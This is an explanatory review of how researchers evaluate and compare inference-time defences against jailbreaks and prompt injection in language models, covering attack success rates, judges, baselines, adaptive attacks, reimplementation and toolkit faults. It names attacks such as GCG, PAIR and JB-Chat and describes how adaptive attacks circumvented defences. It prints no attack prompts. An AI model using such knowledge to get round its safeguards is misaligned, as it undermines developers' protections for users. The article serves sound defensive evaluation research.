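# Reproducibility and fair baselines when comparing inference-time defences for language models

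## What is compared when two defences are compared

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as for help with fraud or weapons, but users keep finding attacks that get round the refusals. An inference-time defence is a safeguard that works while the model runs, without changing its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Researchers publish new defences every month, usually with a table in which the new one stops more attacks than earlier ones. To judge such a table, a reader has to know what each number measures.

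### Attacks and defences

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its developer meant it to refuse. Prompt injection hides instructions in data that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from the user's task. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two by who attacks whom. The user works against the model's developer in a jailbreak, while in a prompt injection an outsider works against the user, for instance to extract private data or delete files. Many defences address only one of these problems, and a good result on jailbreaks is no evidence that a defence works against prompt injection.

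In safety training, developers change a model's weights by rewarding it for refusing or training it on known jailbreaks. An inference-time defence is added to an existing model without changing its weights. Some defences need only the model's input and output text, so an operator can use them with a model whose weights are secret. Others need access to the model's internal computation.

The simplest defences put extra instructions around the user's request, or repeat the request after any untrusted data so that the model keeps to its task. A second family perturbs the input and takes a vote. SmoothLLM, for example, runs the model on several randomly altered copies of a prompt and goes with the majority. Filters inspect the prompt before the model receives it, or the response before the user does, and block what looks dangerous. A perplexity filter blocks prompts that a language model rates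 as very improbable text, while other filters use a classifier trained to recognise harmful content.

The remaining families act during generation. Decoding-time control changes how the model picks each next token, for example by making unsafe continuations less likely. Activation steering alters the numbers that pass between the model's layers to push it towards refusal. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak defences, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) sort defences by stage into pre-processing, intra-processing and post-processing. They reserve the word "guardrail" for mechanisms that monitor and control a model's interactions, and treat prompt-based methods as a separate class. Other authors use the term "test-time defences", so two papers may differ on which methods the field includes.

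### Attack success rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a response scored as harmful. Take $n$ requests $G_1, \dots, G_n$ and let the attack draw up to $k$ responses for each. With $R_{ij}$ for the response to attempt $j$ on request $i$, the rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{1\le j\le k} J(R_{ij}, G_i).$$

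Here the judge $J$ is a rule, classifier or language model that returns 1 for a response it classifies as harmful and 0 otherwise, and $k$ is the attempt budget. Because the formula takes the maximum over $k$ attempts, one success is enough, so a larger budget can raise the ASR but not lower it. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, a budget of 20 would give an ASR of about 64%.

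A filter affects the formula through $R_{ij}$. When it blocks a prompt or a response, the user receives a stock refusal and the judge returns 0. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, an attack succeeds only if the filter lets the exchange through and the model produces harmful content. ASR does not measure how a defence affects other users, so they also measure over-refusal (the blocking of harmless requests), added delay and memory use.

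The formula does not isolate the effect of the defence. The responses also depend on the exact version of the model, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the defence's settings and the attack. The evaluator also chooses the attempt budget, the judge and the requests. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) held most of these fixed in a shared harness (common code that runs models, attacks, defences and judges under the same settings). It tested three defences on Vicuna-13B, an open model from 2023, using 100 harmful requests and four published attacks. One of the three, Erase-and-Check, runs a safety classifier on a prompt and on shortened versions of it.

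| Attack | Undefended model | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 80% | 3% | 4% | 17% |
| PAIR | 69% | 69% | 55% | 0% |
| JB-Chat | 90% | 90% | 73% | 1% |
| Prompt with RS | 89% | 88% | 68% | 24% |

The perplexity filter has an ASR of 3% or of 90%, depending on the row. Its rank changes too. Under GCG it comes out best of the three and Erase-and-Check worst; under each of the other attacks the order is exactly reversed. GCG tends to produce gibberish, which a perplexity filter catches easily, and the other attacks mostly use readable text. (With 100 requests, the gap between 3% and 4% is a single request.)

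For all the defended figures, Chao and colleagues took prompts that had worked on the undefended model and replayed them against each defence. These prompts formed a static attack set, a fixed collection made without regard to the defence under test. An adaptive attack, designed or optimised against the particular defence, might do better, so Chao and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound on the worst case.

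Changing the model affects the results as much as changing the attack. Under PAIR, SmoothLLM had an ASR of 55% on Vicuna, 19% on GPT-4, 5% on GPT-3.5 and 0% on Llama-2. PAIR also had an ASR of 0% on Llama-2 with no defence, so the Llama-2 result is not evidence that SmoothLLM helped. Compared with no defence, SmoothLLM lowered the ASR by 66 percentage points on GPT-3.5 but by only about 15 on Vicuna and on GPT-4. A paper that tested only one of these models would have given a poor account of the defence, even if its results for that model were fair.

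The choice of judge matters about as much. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 300 prompts and responses, then compared six judges with the majority verdict. Agreement ranged from 56% for a string-matching rule to 91% for Llama-3-70B with a custom prompt. The string-matching rule counted 64% of the harmless cases as jailbreaks, while the classifier Llama Guard missed 61% of the harmful ones, so the two would produce very different attack success rates on identical responses.

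A judge can also favour one defence over another. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that a defence whose output filter resembles the judge may score almost perfectly, because the filter blocks exactly the responses the judge would mark as harmful, and the judge fails to flag those the filter misses. For a similar reason, Chao and colleagues bar submissions to their benchmark from using its judge, to keep methods from overfitting to that judge.

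Even a careful rerun can disagree with the original paper. The GCG attack succeeded somewhat less often in *JailbreakBench* than in earlier reports, which Chao and colleagues attribute mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge. Results on commercial models are also hard to reproduce because companies update the models without notice, as Rando and colleagues point out. The JB-Chat prompt, a well-known template from a public website, worked on 90% of requests with Vicuna and on none with either GPT model. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably patched its models against it. Anyone who tested a defence with that prompt before and after such a patch would have seen an improvement caused by the patch.

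### Two meanings of "baseline"

Papers use the word "baseline" in two senses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report reducing the accuracy of most of the defended image classifiers they studied to that of a "baseline model", meaning a classifier without the defence. Chao and colleagues use "baseline defenses" to mean existing methods, including SmoothLLM and the perplexity filter, with which new defences can be compared.

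Comparing a new defence with the undefended model shows how much it achieves, while comparing it with a baseline defence, an earlier defence used for comparison, shows whether it is an advance. In the PAIR row above, SmoothLLM improves on the undefended model by 14 points, and on the perplexity filter by the same amount because the filter gave no improvement there. It does 55 points worse than Erase-and-Check. An author could use either of the first two comparisons to call SmoothLLM "better than the baseline", but it would still be false to call it state of the art. A state-of-the-art claim requires comparison with both the undefended model and the strongest available rival defence, run under the same conditions.

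### Repeating, reproducing and replicating a result

Running a rival defence under the same conditions usually means running it again, and the terms for doing so have changed. In 2020 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, swapped its definitions of "reproduce" and "replicate" to match usage in other sciences. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) now says that a different team reproduces a result if it obtains the same result with the original team's artifacts (code, data and scripts), and replicates it if it does so with artifacts it developed completely independently. Repeating a result is the weakest check, since it only requires the original team to reliably obtain its own result again. Papers from before the swap may use "reproduce" and "replicate" the other way round.

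For defences, the difference between reproduction and replication depends on the code used. A team that runs the official code, released by the method's authors, in the original set-up is attempting a reproduction. A reimplementation, which others write from the paper, comes closer to replication, but only if they worked without the official code, which many consult where the paper is unclear. An earlier version of ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* allows the new results to differ from the original ones within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment, as long as the paper's main claims still hold.

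Testing a defence on a new model, with a new judge and a new set of requests, is a new experiment, so a different result does not mean there was an error in the original paper.

### The precedent of adversarial images

A reproducible figure can still be a poor measure of a defence. Researchers on image classifiers learned this before language models became the main concern. They studied adversarial images, which are pictures with changes that people hardly notice but that make a classifier give the wrong label. The threat model, meaning the attacker's assumed knowledge, access and resources, was easy to state in that field. A common version caps the change to each pixel at 8/255 of its range and gives the attacker full knowledge of the network. The score is robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

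In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference. They excluded defences with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that holds under stated conditions. Attacks on image classifiers normally follow the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the pixels most increase the classifier's error. Seven of the nine defences made that gradient useless, by design or by accident, so standard attacks missed adversarial images that still existed. With attacks that accounted for this, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially, staying within the threat model that each defence's paper had set.

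One defence that Athalye and colleagues tested combined thermometer encoding, which recodes each pixel value before it reaches the network, with adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial images. They reproduced the claimed robust accuracy of 80% with the original attack, but their own attack reduced it to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding held at about 50%, so the encoding had made the network weaker, contrary to the conclusion drawn from the original result.

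The field responded by asking for adaptive attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide for authors, calls tests against non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient". By the count of Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences that had faced an adaptive attack rose from near zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then circumvented all thirteen recent defences they examined, though almost all had passed such a test. They had picked the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate a failure rate for the whole field. The tools they used were already well known. The original authors had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

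*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a standard leaderboard in the same year. It ran AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, on every submitted model, independently of the model's developers. An image counted towards robust accuracy only if the classifier withstood all four attacks. If an outside adaptive attack lowered robust accuracy further, the leaderboard listed that figure as well. To keep the results reliable, it excluded classifiers with zero gradients, randomness or an optimisation loop at run time, because no standard attack could measure them dependably. A language-model defence built on random perturbation, such as SmoothLLM, would have been excluded for its randomness.

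Critics have faulted the standard test, AutoAttack, for opposite reasons. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program that searches for an attack suited to each defence and clearly beat AutoAttack on 10 of 24 defences. This is also some evidence against the view of Tramèr and colleagues that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack's default setting changes images so heavily that simple detectors catch nearly all of them.

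Language models lack the features that made even this much standardisation possible. Rando and colleagues point out that text has no equivalent of a cap on pixel changes, since a harmful answer is a failure whatever prompt produced it, and that people still find stronger attacks than programs do. Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that most defence papers had gone back to static attack sets or to generic automated attacks with small budgets, which they consider worse than practice in adversarial machine learning a decade earlier. Chao and colleagues built their leaderboard on RobustBench's code and standardised how defences run and how responses are scored. Unlike RobustBench, they did not fix the attack, because they expected a proper attack to differ from one defence to the next.

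## How defence papers choose and run their rivals

Researchers who propose a defence have to pick rival defences to compare it with, get them running and choose their settings. Any of these steps can change the result of the comparison, and papers vary in how much they disclose about them.

The five papers compared here are a small hand-picked sample, so they can show that a practice occurs but not how common it is. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, propose SafeProbing, which pauses at random points during generation and measures how readily the model would go on to call its own text illegal and unethical. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, track the model's internal state and call a judge when that state drifts towards a region associated with harmful requests. Chen, Zhang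 and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, add a single example of a refusal to the end of the input. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, weaken or reverse part of the model's computation when its attention becomes unusually diffuse. *AdaSteer* (2025), which presents an activation-steering defence, is included because its results reappear in Dang and colleagues' table.

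In the table below, "not stated" means that the passage introducing the rivals does not say, though an appendix may.

| Paper | Baseline defences (year) | Code, and parts retrained | Rivals' settings | Models in the main comparison | Attacks and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | ICD (2023); SafeDecoding, DRO, Backtranslation, RobustAligned, SelfEval (2024); SmoothLLM (2025) | Official code for three, third-party code for four; SafeDecoding and DRO retrained | Defaults for SafeDecoding; otherwise not stated | Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B | 7 attacks; Llama Guard 3 |
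| Liu and colleagues | Llama Guard 3, Self-Guard, Goal Prioritization (2024); Qwen3Guard (2025) | Not stated | Both guard models check prompts only; otherwise not stated | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B | 12 attacks; GPT-4o |
| Chen and colleagues | ICD, perplexity filter (2023); Goal Prioritization (2024); two defences that retrain the model | Not stated | Not stated | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 attacks; Llama Guard 3 |
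| Dang and colleagues | ROSE, Self-CD, InferAligner (2024); Jailbreak Antidote, Surgical, CAST, AdaSteer (2025); AlphaSteer (2026), in an appendix | Not stated | Not stated | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B | 7 attacks; GPT-4o |
| *AdaSteer* | ROSE, Self-CD, InferAligner (2024); Jailbreak Antidote, Surgical, CAST (2025) | Not stated | Varied for two of the six | The same three as Dang and colleagues | The same 7 attacks; GPT-4o |

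Papers do not always compare a new defence with the ones most similar to it. TrajGuard acts during generation, and Liu and colleagues discuss several other defences that do so, including SafeDecoding. Yet all four rivals in their table are of other kinds: two guard models, a defence that retrains the model and one that adds instructions to the prompt. Chen and colleagues did better by including ICD, which, like their own defence, shows the model examples of refusals. On GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, they could run only ICD and Goal Prioritization, because the perplexity filter needs token probabilities and the other two defences need access to the weights.

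Some rivals' figures may come from an earlier paper. Dang and colleagues report results for seven rivals, including AdaSteer, under seven attacks on three models. All 147 figures match those in *AdaSteer*. Dang and colleagues do not say whether they copied the figures or reran the experiments. An exact rerun on the same prompts could produce the same figures, although a GPT-4o judge would probably judge a few responses differently. If they copied the figures, a 2025 version of GPT-4o judged the rivals and a later version may have judged TERM.

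### One comparison in detail

In the sample, only Zhao and colleagues explain where each rival's code came from. They report the share of attacks each defence stopped; subtracting it from 100% gives the ASR. The averages over their seven jailbreak attacks are as follows.

| Defence | Source of the code | ASR on Qwen2.5-7B | ASR on Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | | 69.0% | 87.7% |
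| SafeDecoding | Official, with newly trained adapters | 67.3% | 80.7% |
| ICD | Third party | 66.0% | 81.3% |
| DRO | Official, with newly trained prompts | 61.6% | 71.2% |
| SmoothLLM | Third party | 55.8% | 73.8% |
| RobustAligned | Third party | 37.7% | 52.6% |
| SelfEval | Third party | 19.9% | 6.4% |
| Backtranslation | Official | 14.5% | 24.9% |
| SafeProbing | Zhao and colleagues' own | 4.9% | 1.8% |

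Zhao and colleagues built on the official code for Backtranslation, which has the model guess from its own response what the user really wanted. Using official code is the safest way to make a comparison fair, because it leaves little room to misread the method. However, settings chosen for older models may still not suit Qwen or Mistral.

SafeDecoding was harder to run because it needs an adapter, a small set of extra weights, trained for each model. Adding the adapter to the base model produces a safety-trained "expert", and SafeDecoding compares the token probabilities of the two while choosing the first two tokens. The official repository had no adapters for Qwen or Mistral, so Zhao and colleagues trained their own with the official scripts and tested SafeDecoding with those adapters and the default decoding settings.

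The ported defence, SafeDecoding, barely lowered the Qwen model's average attack success rate, from 69.0% to 67.3%. It raised the success rate of one attack, IFSJ, from 6.2% to 32.5%, while lowering the average for the other six from about 80% to 73%.

This weak result has at least two possible explanations. The new adapters may be worse than ones SafeDecoding's developers would have trained, or the method may be unsuited to these attacks, since it intervenes only at the first two tokens and a response can turn harmful later. Testing the same port on a model with an official adapter would help distinguish these explanations, but Zhao and colleagues compared SafeDecoding only on Qwen and Mistral. Their result is good evidence about this port but weaker evidence about SafeDecoding itself. The same reservation applies less strongly to DRO, which puts a learned sequence of numbers before the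 prompt. Zhao and colleagues trained that sequence afresh, using the official code and data.

The remaining four rivals came from AISafetyLab, an open toolkit by another research group. Developers of third-party code have no stake in the new defence, and papers that share the code are easier to compare. But an error in the toolkit will affect every paper that uses it, and a reimplementation may differ from the original method. SelfEval, in which the model reviews its own response, came from the toolkit and was the strongest rival on Mistral, so the toolkit's rivals were not uniformly weak.

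### Why baselines go out of date

A fair comparison can be out of date by the time readers see it, most obviously because new defences have appeared. In January 2026, Zhao and colleagues compared SafeProbing mainly with defences from 2023 and 2024. The only rival with a later date is SmoothLLM, which they cite in its 2025 journal version, although Chao and colleagues had already tested it in *JailbreakBench* in 2024. Zhao and colleagues describe RDS, a 2025 defence that favours safer tokens at every step of generation, but did not run it.

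Adding one newer rival to a comparison can change its conclusion. Dang and colleagues report that TERM has the lowest average ASR of the defences in their main table on all three models. In an appendix, they compare TERM with AlphaSteer, a more recent steering defence, on six attacks that also appear in AlphaSteer's published evaluation.

| Model | ASR, AlphaSteer | ASR, TERM | Over-refusal, AlphaSteer | Over-refusal, TERM |
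|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% | 3.0% | 8.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.2% | 1.7% | 4.4% | 1.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 10.8% | 20.8% | 5.2% |

AlphaSteer stops more attacks than TERM on two of the three models, by a wide margin on Gemma, so the claim that TERM has the lowest attack success rate (ASR) holds only against the older rivals. TERM refuses fewer harmless requests on all three models, so an operator could reasonably prefer either defence.

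Newer models cause a different problem, because their own refusal behaviour differs. In Dang and colleagues' tests, the average ASR without a defence was 58.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 5.4% for the newer Qwen3.5-9B. TERM lowered the newer model's ASR by only one percentage point. But progress is not uniform, as the undefended Gemma3-4B still had an ASR of 57.3%.

The ranking of rival defences can also change from model to model, so a rival chosen for its strength on one model may be a weak baseline on another. In a second experiment with four attacks, Zhao and colleagues found an average ASR of 25% for Backtranslation and 58% for RobustAligned on Qwen2.5-7B. On Llama-3.1-8B the figures were about 52% and 13%. However, RobustAligned's low ASR on Llama came with many more refusals of harmless prompts. It refused 167 of 250, while Backtranslation refused 15.

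Papers in the sample often compare their defence with fewer rivals, or none, when they test newer models. Dang and colleagues tested TERM on nine additional models but compared it only with the undefended versions. Zhao and colleagues kept two of their seven rivals for the additional models. Liu and colleagues report an average ASR of 5% for TrajGuard on Qwen3-32B but give no figure for any rival or for the undefended model, so readers cannot tell how much the defence contributed.

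Attacks also become outdated. Dang and colleagues mention attacks published in 2025 and 2026, but their main comparison uses the seven attacks already in *AdaSteer*. Keeping the attacks fixed makes figures comparable between papers, but it also lets developers know the test in advance and leaves out newer attacks.

### What conferences ask for

Conferences accept that authors cannot compare their work with everything. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, had a mid-May submission deadline in 2025, and its call for papers classed papers that appeared online after 1 March as contemporaneous. Reviewers were not to reject a submission because of how it compared with such work. Authors were still expected to cite and discuss it, and to run experimental comparisons as far as feasible.

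The reviewer guide for ICLR 2025, another leading conference, did not require authors to compare their work with papers published at a peer-reviewed venue in the previous four months. It also allowed reviewers to excuse authors who did not know of a paper available only as a preprint. A defence could therefore circulate as a preprint for much longer than four months before authors had to compare with it.

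These windows explain some omissions but not a gap of a year or more. RDS, for example, appeared in the proceedings of a summer 2025 conference, too early to count as contemporaneous under either rule for a paper written in January 2026. Both rules cover only the timing of rival work, not which code authors should use for it or how much effort they should put into its settings.

### Unequal tuning

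Even a current rival run from official code can lose because its settings do not suit the test. Authors know their own method best and have good reason to make it work, but they may run a rival once with its default settings.

Zhao and colleagues tried seven values of one SafeProbing training parameter on a separate validation set, and chose 0.5 for Qwen, 0.7 for Mistral and 0.4 for Llama. Using a validation set is good practice because it keeps the test data from influencing the choice. The different values suggest that one setting does not suit every model, so SafeDecoding's defaults may not have been right for Qwen and Mistral.

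They also tested SafeProbing without its training step and concluded that even this version beat the baseline defences. On Mistral, with the detection threshold they used elsewhere, its average ASR over three attacks was 12.6%, compared with 31.9% for Backtranslation and 46.9% for RobustAligned, the two rivals in the same table. The table leaves out SelfEval, which averaged 9.0% on the same three attacks in the paper's main results. That is better than the untrained SafeProbing but worse than the trained version, which averaged 2.2%. SafeProbing's lead over its strongest rival on Mistral therefore depends on training.

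Small margins are especially sensitive to tuning. Dang and colleagues tried twelve combinations of two of TERM's settings on Llama-3.1-8B, and measured over-refusal on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. TERM refused 1.2% of them with its default settings and at least 2.0% with each of the other eleven combinations. AdaSteer refused 1.6%, so within this sweep TERM beats it on XSTest only at the default, and by a single prompt. Dang and colleagues present the sweep as a test of sensitivity, not as the way they chose the default. TERM's advantage against attacks looks less sensitive to these settings, since its ASR stayed at 5.5% or below in all twelve combinations.

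A rival can also lose because of how researchers deploy it. Liu and colleagues let the two safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, inspect only the prompt, while TrajGuard's judge sees the prompt and the response so far. Liu and colleagues cite the survey by Wang and colleagues, which found that the same guard model catches many more attacks when it also checks responses. When an attack encoded the request as a cipher, Llama Guard 3 left the ASR unchanged on all four models. Qwen3Guard did much better, and its average ASR on Mistral was 9%, compared with 10% for TrajGuard.

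Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3Guard on separate examples of the cipher attack and one other difficult attack, and used it as TrajGuard's judge. On Mistral, this lowered TrajGuard's ASR from 19% to 10% for the cipher attack and from 19% to 6% for the other. As a rival, Qwen3Guard had rates of 25% and 35%, but it did not see the response and apparently had not had the extra training. A fairer test of TrajGuard's monitoring would use the trained Qwen3Guard as the rival and give it the full response. Checking a finished response delays the user, and low delay is one of TrajGuard's main aims, so the comparison should report both versions of the rival, with their delays.

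In the sample, only *AdaSteer* reports in its main text that it deliberately varied its rivals' settings. It did so for Jailbreak Antidote and Surgical, which it calls the most advanced of the rivals, and found that settings that made them safer also increased over-refusal and reduced usefulness. This is better evidence than a single run at the default settings, though *AdaSteer* did not do the same for the other four rivals.

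In other parts of machine learning, neglected baselines have made new methods look better than they were. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom gave several language-model architectures the same large-scale automatic tuning in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017). The LSTM, a design from the 1990s, then outperformed more recent architectures that researchers had presented as improvements on it, which showed that much of the apparent progress had come from differences in tuning.

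Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach reached a similar result for recommender systems in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019). They examined 18 neural methods from leading conferences and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Once properly tuned, simple methods such as recommending what similar users liked often beat six of the seven. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. These studies show that many papers can agree on a trend that disappears when somebody tunes the older methods with equal care, though they do not prove that jailbreak defences have the same problem.

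### The authors' side

Tuning a rival defence as carefully as one's own can take days of computation. Zhao and colleagues found that RobustAligned, a detection-based rival that checks many shortened copies of a prompt, added 38 seconds per response on ordinary questions and made generation about eight times slower. At that rate, one run over their seven attacks, with 520 prompts each, would add about 38 hours of computation for each model. Trying seven settings, as they did for their own method, would add about eleven days.

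For this reason, Zhao and colleagues shortened the preparation of one attack, used fewer requests for the additional models, and applied a second judge to only part of the Qwen results. *AdaSteer* also tested only models of moderate size, citing limited computing resources. A small university group that had to tune every rival on every model might have to test fewer rivals, which would weaken the comparison in another way.

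Page limits push details about rival defences out of the main text. Zhao and colleagues describe their rivals' code in an appendix, and Dang and colleagues put the AlphaSteer comparison in one. Appendices usually have room for this information, so a page limit is a weak reason to omit it entirely.

The speed of publication is harder to overcome. AlphaSteer circulated as a preprint in 2025 and appeared in conference proceedings in 2026. If a new defence comes out while another group is finishing its experiments, adding it to the comparison may require new adapters, new settings and a run on every model, and yet another defence may come out before that work is done.

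Disclosure takes much less work than a new experiment, but it exposes authors to criticism. Readers can question the SafeDecoding result because Zhao and colleagues said they had trained the adapters themselves. A paper that gives only a rival's name and score may have the same weakness, but its readers cannot find it.

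## What happens when the code is missing

Researchers often cannot get the code they need to run a rival defence. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for the official code of 382 papers on jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination (false statements by a model) that appeared in the two years after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Only 44% had an accessible repository. The sample includes attacks as well as defences. It comes from curated reading lists, so the share may well be lower among less prominent papers.

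Published code does not always run. Chu and colleagues also examined 31 benchmarks, whose creators have more reason than most to release usable code. Two doctoral researchers each spent up to four hours on every available repository. Taking the better of their two results for each benchmark, 39% ran as published and another 29% ran only after changes. The rest had no code, contained only data, or failed.

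Repairing old code can make results harder to compare. Six repositories had problems because OpenAI's Python library had changed how programs call the company's models. One tester rewrote the calls following OpenAI's migration guide, while the other wrote wrappers or altered the library itself. Both got the code to run. Chu and colleagues did not measure whether the two repairs led to different scores, but readers could not tell which repair had been used from a paper that named only the benchmark.

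### Rebuilding a method from its paper

Without official code, researchers have to rely on a reimplementation. The most direct evidence on how well this works concerns attacks. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rebuild 30 published jailbreak attacks, 22 with access to official code and eight from the papers alone. One agent wrote a plan, a second wrote the code, and a third compared the code with the plan line by line and asked for corrections.

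Fang and colleagues then ran each rebuilt attack on the dataset and model from the original paper, with the original judge where feasible. The new ASR was on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the reported one.

That figure looks almost perfect because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. One attack, SATA-MLM, came out 20 points above its reported rate, and another, ISA, came out 16 points below, so their average gap is only +2 points. Fang and colleagues report a mean absolute gap, which ignores the signs, of 5.7 points. The average gap shows whether the rebuilt attacks are too strong or too weak overall, but the absolute gap is a better guide to how far a reader can trust any one of them.

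The table below groups the attacks by whether the agents had official code. Its figures come from the reported and rebuilt rates for each attack. Three of the gaps that Fang and colleagues print do not match those rates, so the overall absolute gap here is 5.9 points rather than 5.7.

| Available to the agents | Attacks | Mean gap | Mean absolute gap | Range | Attacks with a reported ASR above 90% |
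|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper and official code | 22 | +2.0 | 6.2 | −16.0 to +20.0 | 9 |
| Paper only | 8 | −4.5 | 5.2 | −11.8 to +2.0 | 6 |
| All | 30 | +0.26 | 5.9 | −16.0 to +20.0 | 15 |

Six of the eight attacks rebuilt without code fell short of their reported rates. The missing code may not be the reason, because these eight differ from the other 22 attacks in other ways. Six of the eight had reported rates above 90%, which left little room for a rebuilt version to do better. The four attacks that exceeded their reported rates by more than 10 points all had official code and reported rates below 80%. Fang and colleagues also replaced human judges with GPT-4o for three of the eight, but for none of the other 22.

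A second experiment avoids most of these problems. Fang and colleagues rebuilt each of five attacks twice, once from its paper alone and once from the paper and the official code. The average ASR was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it. The gain ranged from about 5 points for two simple attacks to 48.6 points for GTA, one of the most complicated. Fang and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to small details that papers leave out, such as default settings and the exact format of a prompt.

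However, the original papers reported an average of 77.0% for these five attacks. The versions built without code averaged about 10 points below that, and the versions built with code averaged about 9 points above it, so access to the code made the attacks more effective but brought the average little closer to the published figure. Fang and colleagues chose some of the five attacks because those had shown the largest gains in the main experiment, so the average benefit of having code is probably smaller across all attacks.

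A faithful rebuild can still produce a different attack success rate (ASR). Fang and colleagues compared four of the rebuilt attacks with the official code by hand and found that all four preserved the original mechanism, but the ASR for one of them, ReNeLLM, was 13.5 points higher than reported. All four had official code, so this check provides little evidence about the attacks built from papers alone.

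The result also depends on which language model plans the rebuilding. When Fang and colleagues switched the planning model, the ASR of the rebuilt GTA attack fell from 100% to 46%, even though the official code was available. The same switch changed the ASR of PUZZLED, a simple attack rebuilt from its paper alone, by less than 3 percentage points. Results presumably vary between human programmers too, though this experiment did not test that.

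### Limits of the rebuilding study

When a rebuilt attack's success rate fell more than 10 points below the reported rate, Fang and colleagues had a more capable agent look for faults and make one round of repairs. They kept the repaired version only if its success rate was at least as high as before. They did not do the same for attacks that exceeded the reported rate by more than 10 points.

The average is close to zero partly because of this procedure. The repairs cut the average shortfall of six attacks from 16.2 to 7.6 points, which raised the average over all 30 attacks by about 1.7 points. Without the repairs, the overall average would have been roughly −1.5, which is still a small gap.

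The choice of attacks also limits the findings. Fang and colleagues included only papers that reported results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, two common sets of harmful requests, and compared one setting from each paper. They left out attacks that need access to a model's internal computation. Many defences need that access, including activation steering and most decoding-time control, and may be harder to rebuild than an attack that only writes prompts.

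No comparable study of rebuilt defences seems to exist, and Fang and colleagues list automatically rebuilding defences as future work. Their results therefore show that reimplementation can introduce errors of 10 points or more, but not how large the errors are for defences.

When researchers use rebuilt methods to test a new defence, the direction of an error matters more than its size. A rebuilt attack that is too weak makes the new defence look more effective than it is, and a rebuilt rival defence that is too weak makes the new one look better by comparison. Careless reimplementation can therefore favour the new defence twice in the same table, even if nobody intends to mislead.

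### Faults in shared code

Established toolkits save researchers from rebuilding code, but they can contain errors too. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) presents a toolkit for testing language models against jailbreaks and lists faults that its developers found in existing implementations.

Some faults lie in the chat template, the fixed text that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. A model learns one template in training, so a different one is unfamiliar and may change its refusals. Some templates also insert the current date, so the same test can give the model a different input on another day.

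Another fault concerns attacks that search directly over tokens, the units into which a model divides text. Some token sequences cannot come from any typed message, so an attack that relies on one would not work against a real service. Existing tools checked for this, but they examined the attacker's text separately from the surrounding text and missed sequences that became impossible when the two were joined. In 3,000 runs of the GCG attack, a corrected check rejected 2% more candidates than the existing checks, and the problem affected 94% of the runs.

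This and other corrections to token handling raised GCG's ASR by up to 28% on some models, with the same weights, requests and attack algorithm. A defence tested with the uncorrected code could have looked more effective than it was.

Processing several prompts at once to save time can also cause faults. If the prompts differ in length, the model may answer them differently than it would one at a time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the standard method matched the one-at-a-time answer in 19% of cases, compared with 71% for the corrected method. Two teams could therefore get different responses from the same defence and model just because they grouped the prompts differently.

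If every defence in a table uses the same faulty code, their ranking may still be correct even though the percentages are wrong. This is less certain for defences that rewrite the prompt or alter generation, since a fault could affect some more than others. *AdversariaLLM* does not settle the question, because its toolkit is limited to defences built into the model and does not yet support additions such as SmoothLLM.

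### Unidentified and changing models

Rerunning an experiment also requires the same model, and many papers do not identify theirs precisely enough. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) examined 72 peer-reviewed papers from leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. These were all the papers they found whose main contribution depended on a large language model. Two reviewers independently assessed each paper against written guidelines, then discussed their differences and took the hardest cases to a larger group.

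In 53 of the 72 papers, and in part of the work in another nine, the details were too vague to identify the exact model. A paper might, for instance, omit the model's snapshot (a dated version of a hosted model) or its quantisation level (the precision to which the weights are rounded to save memory). None of these 62 papers discussed the problem. Roughly half of the sample studied the security or safety of language models, while the rest used the models for tasks such as finding software faults, so these figures don't describe defence papers alone.

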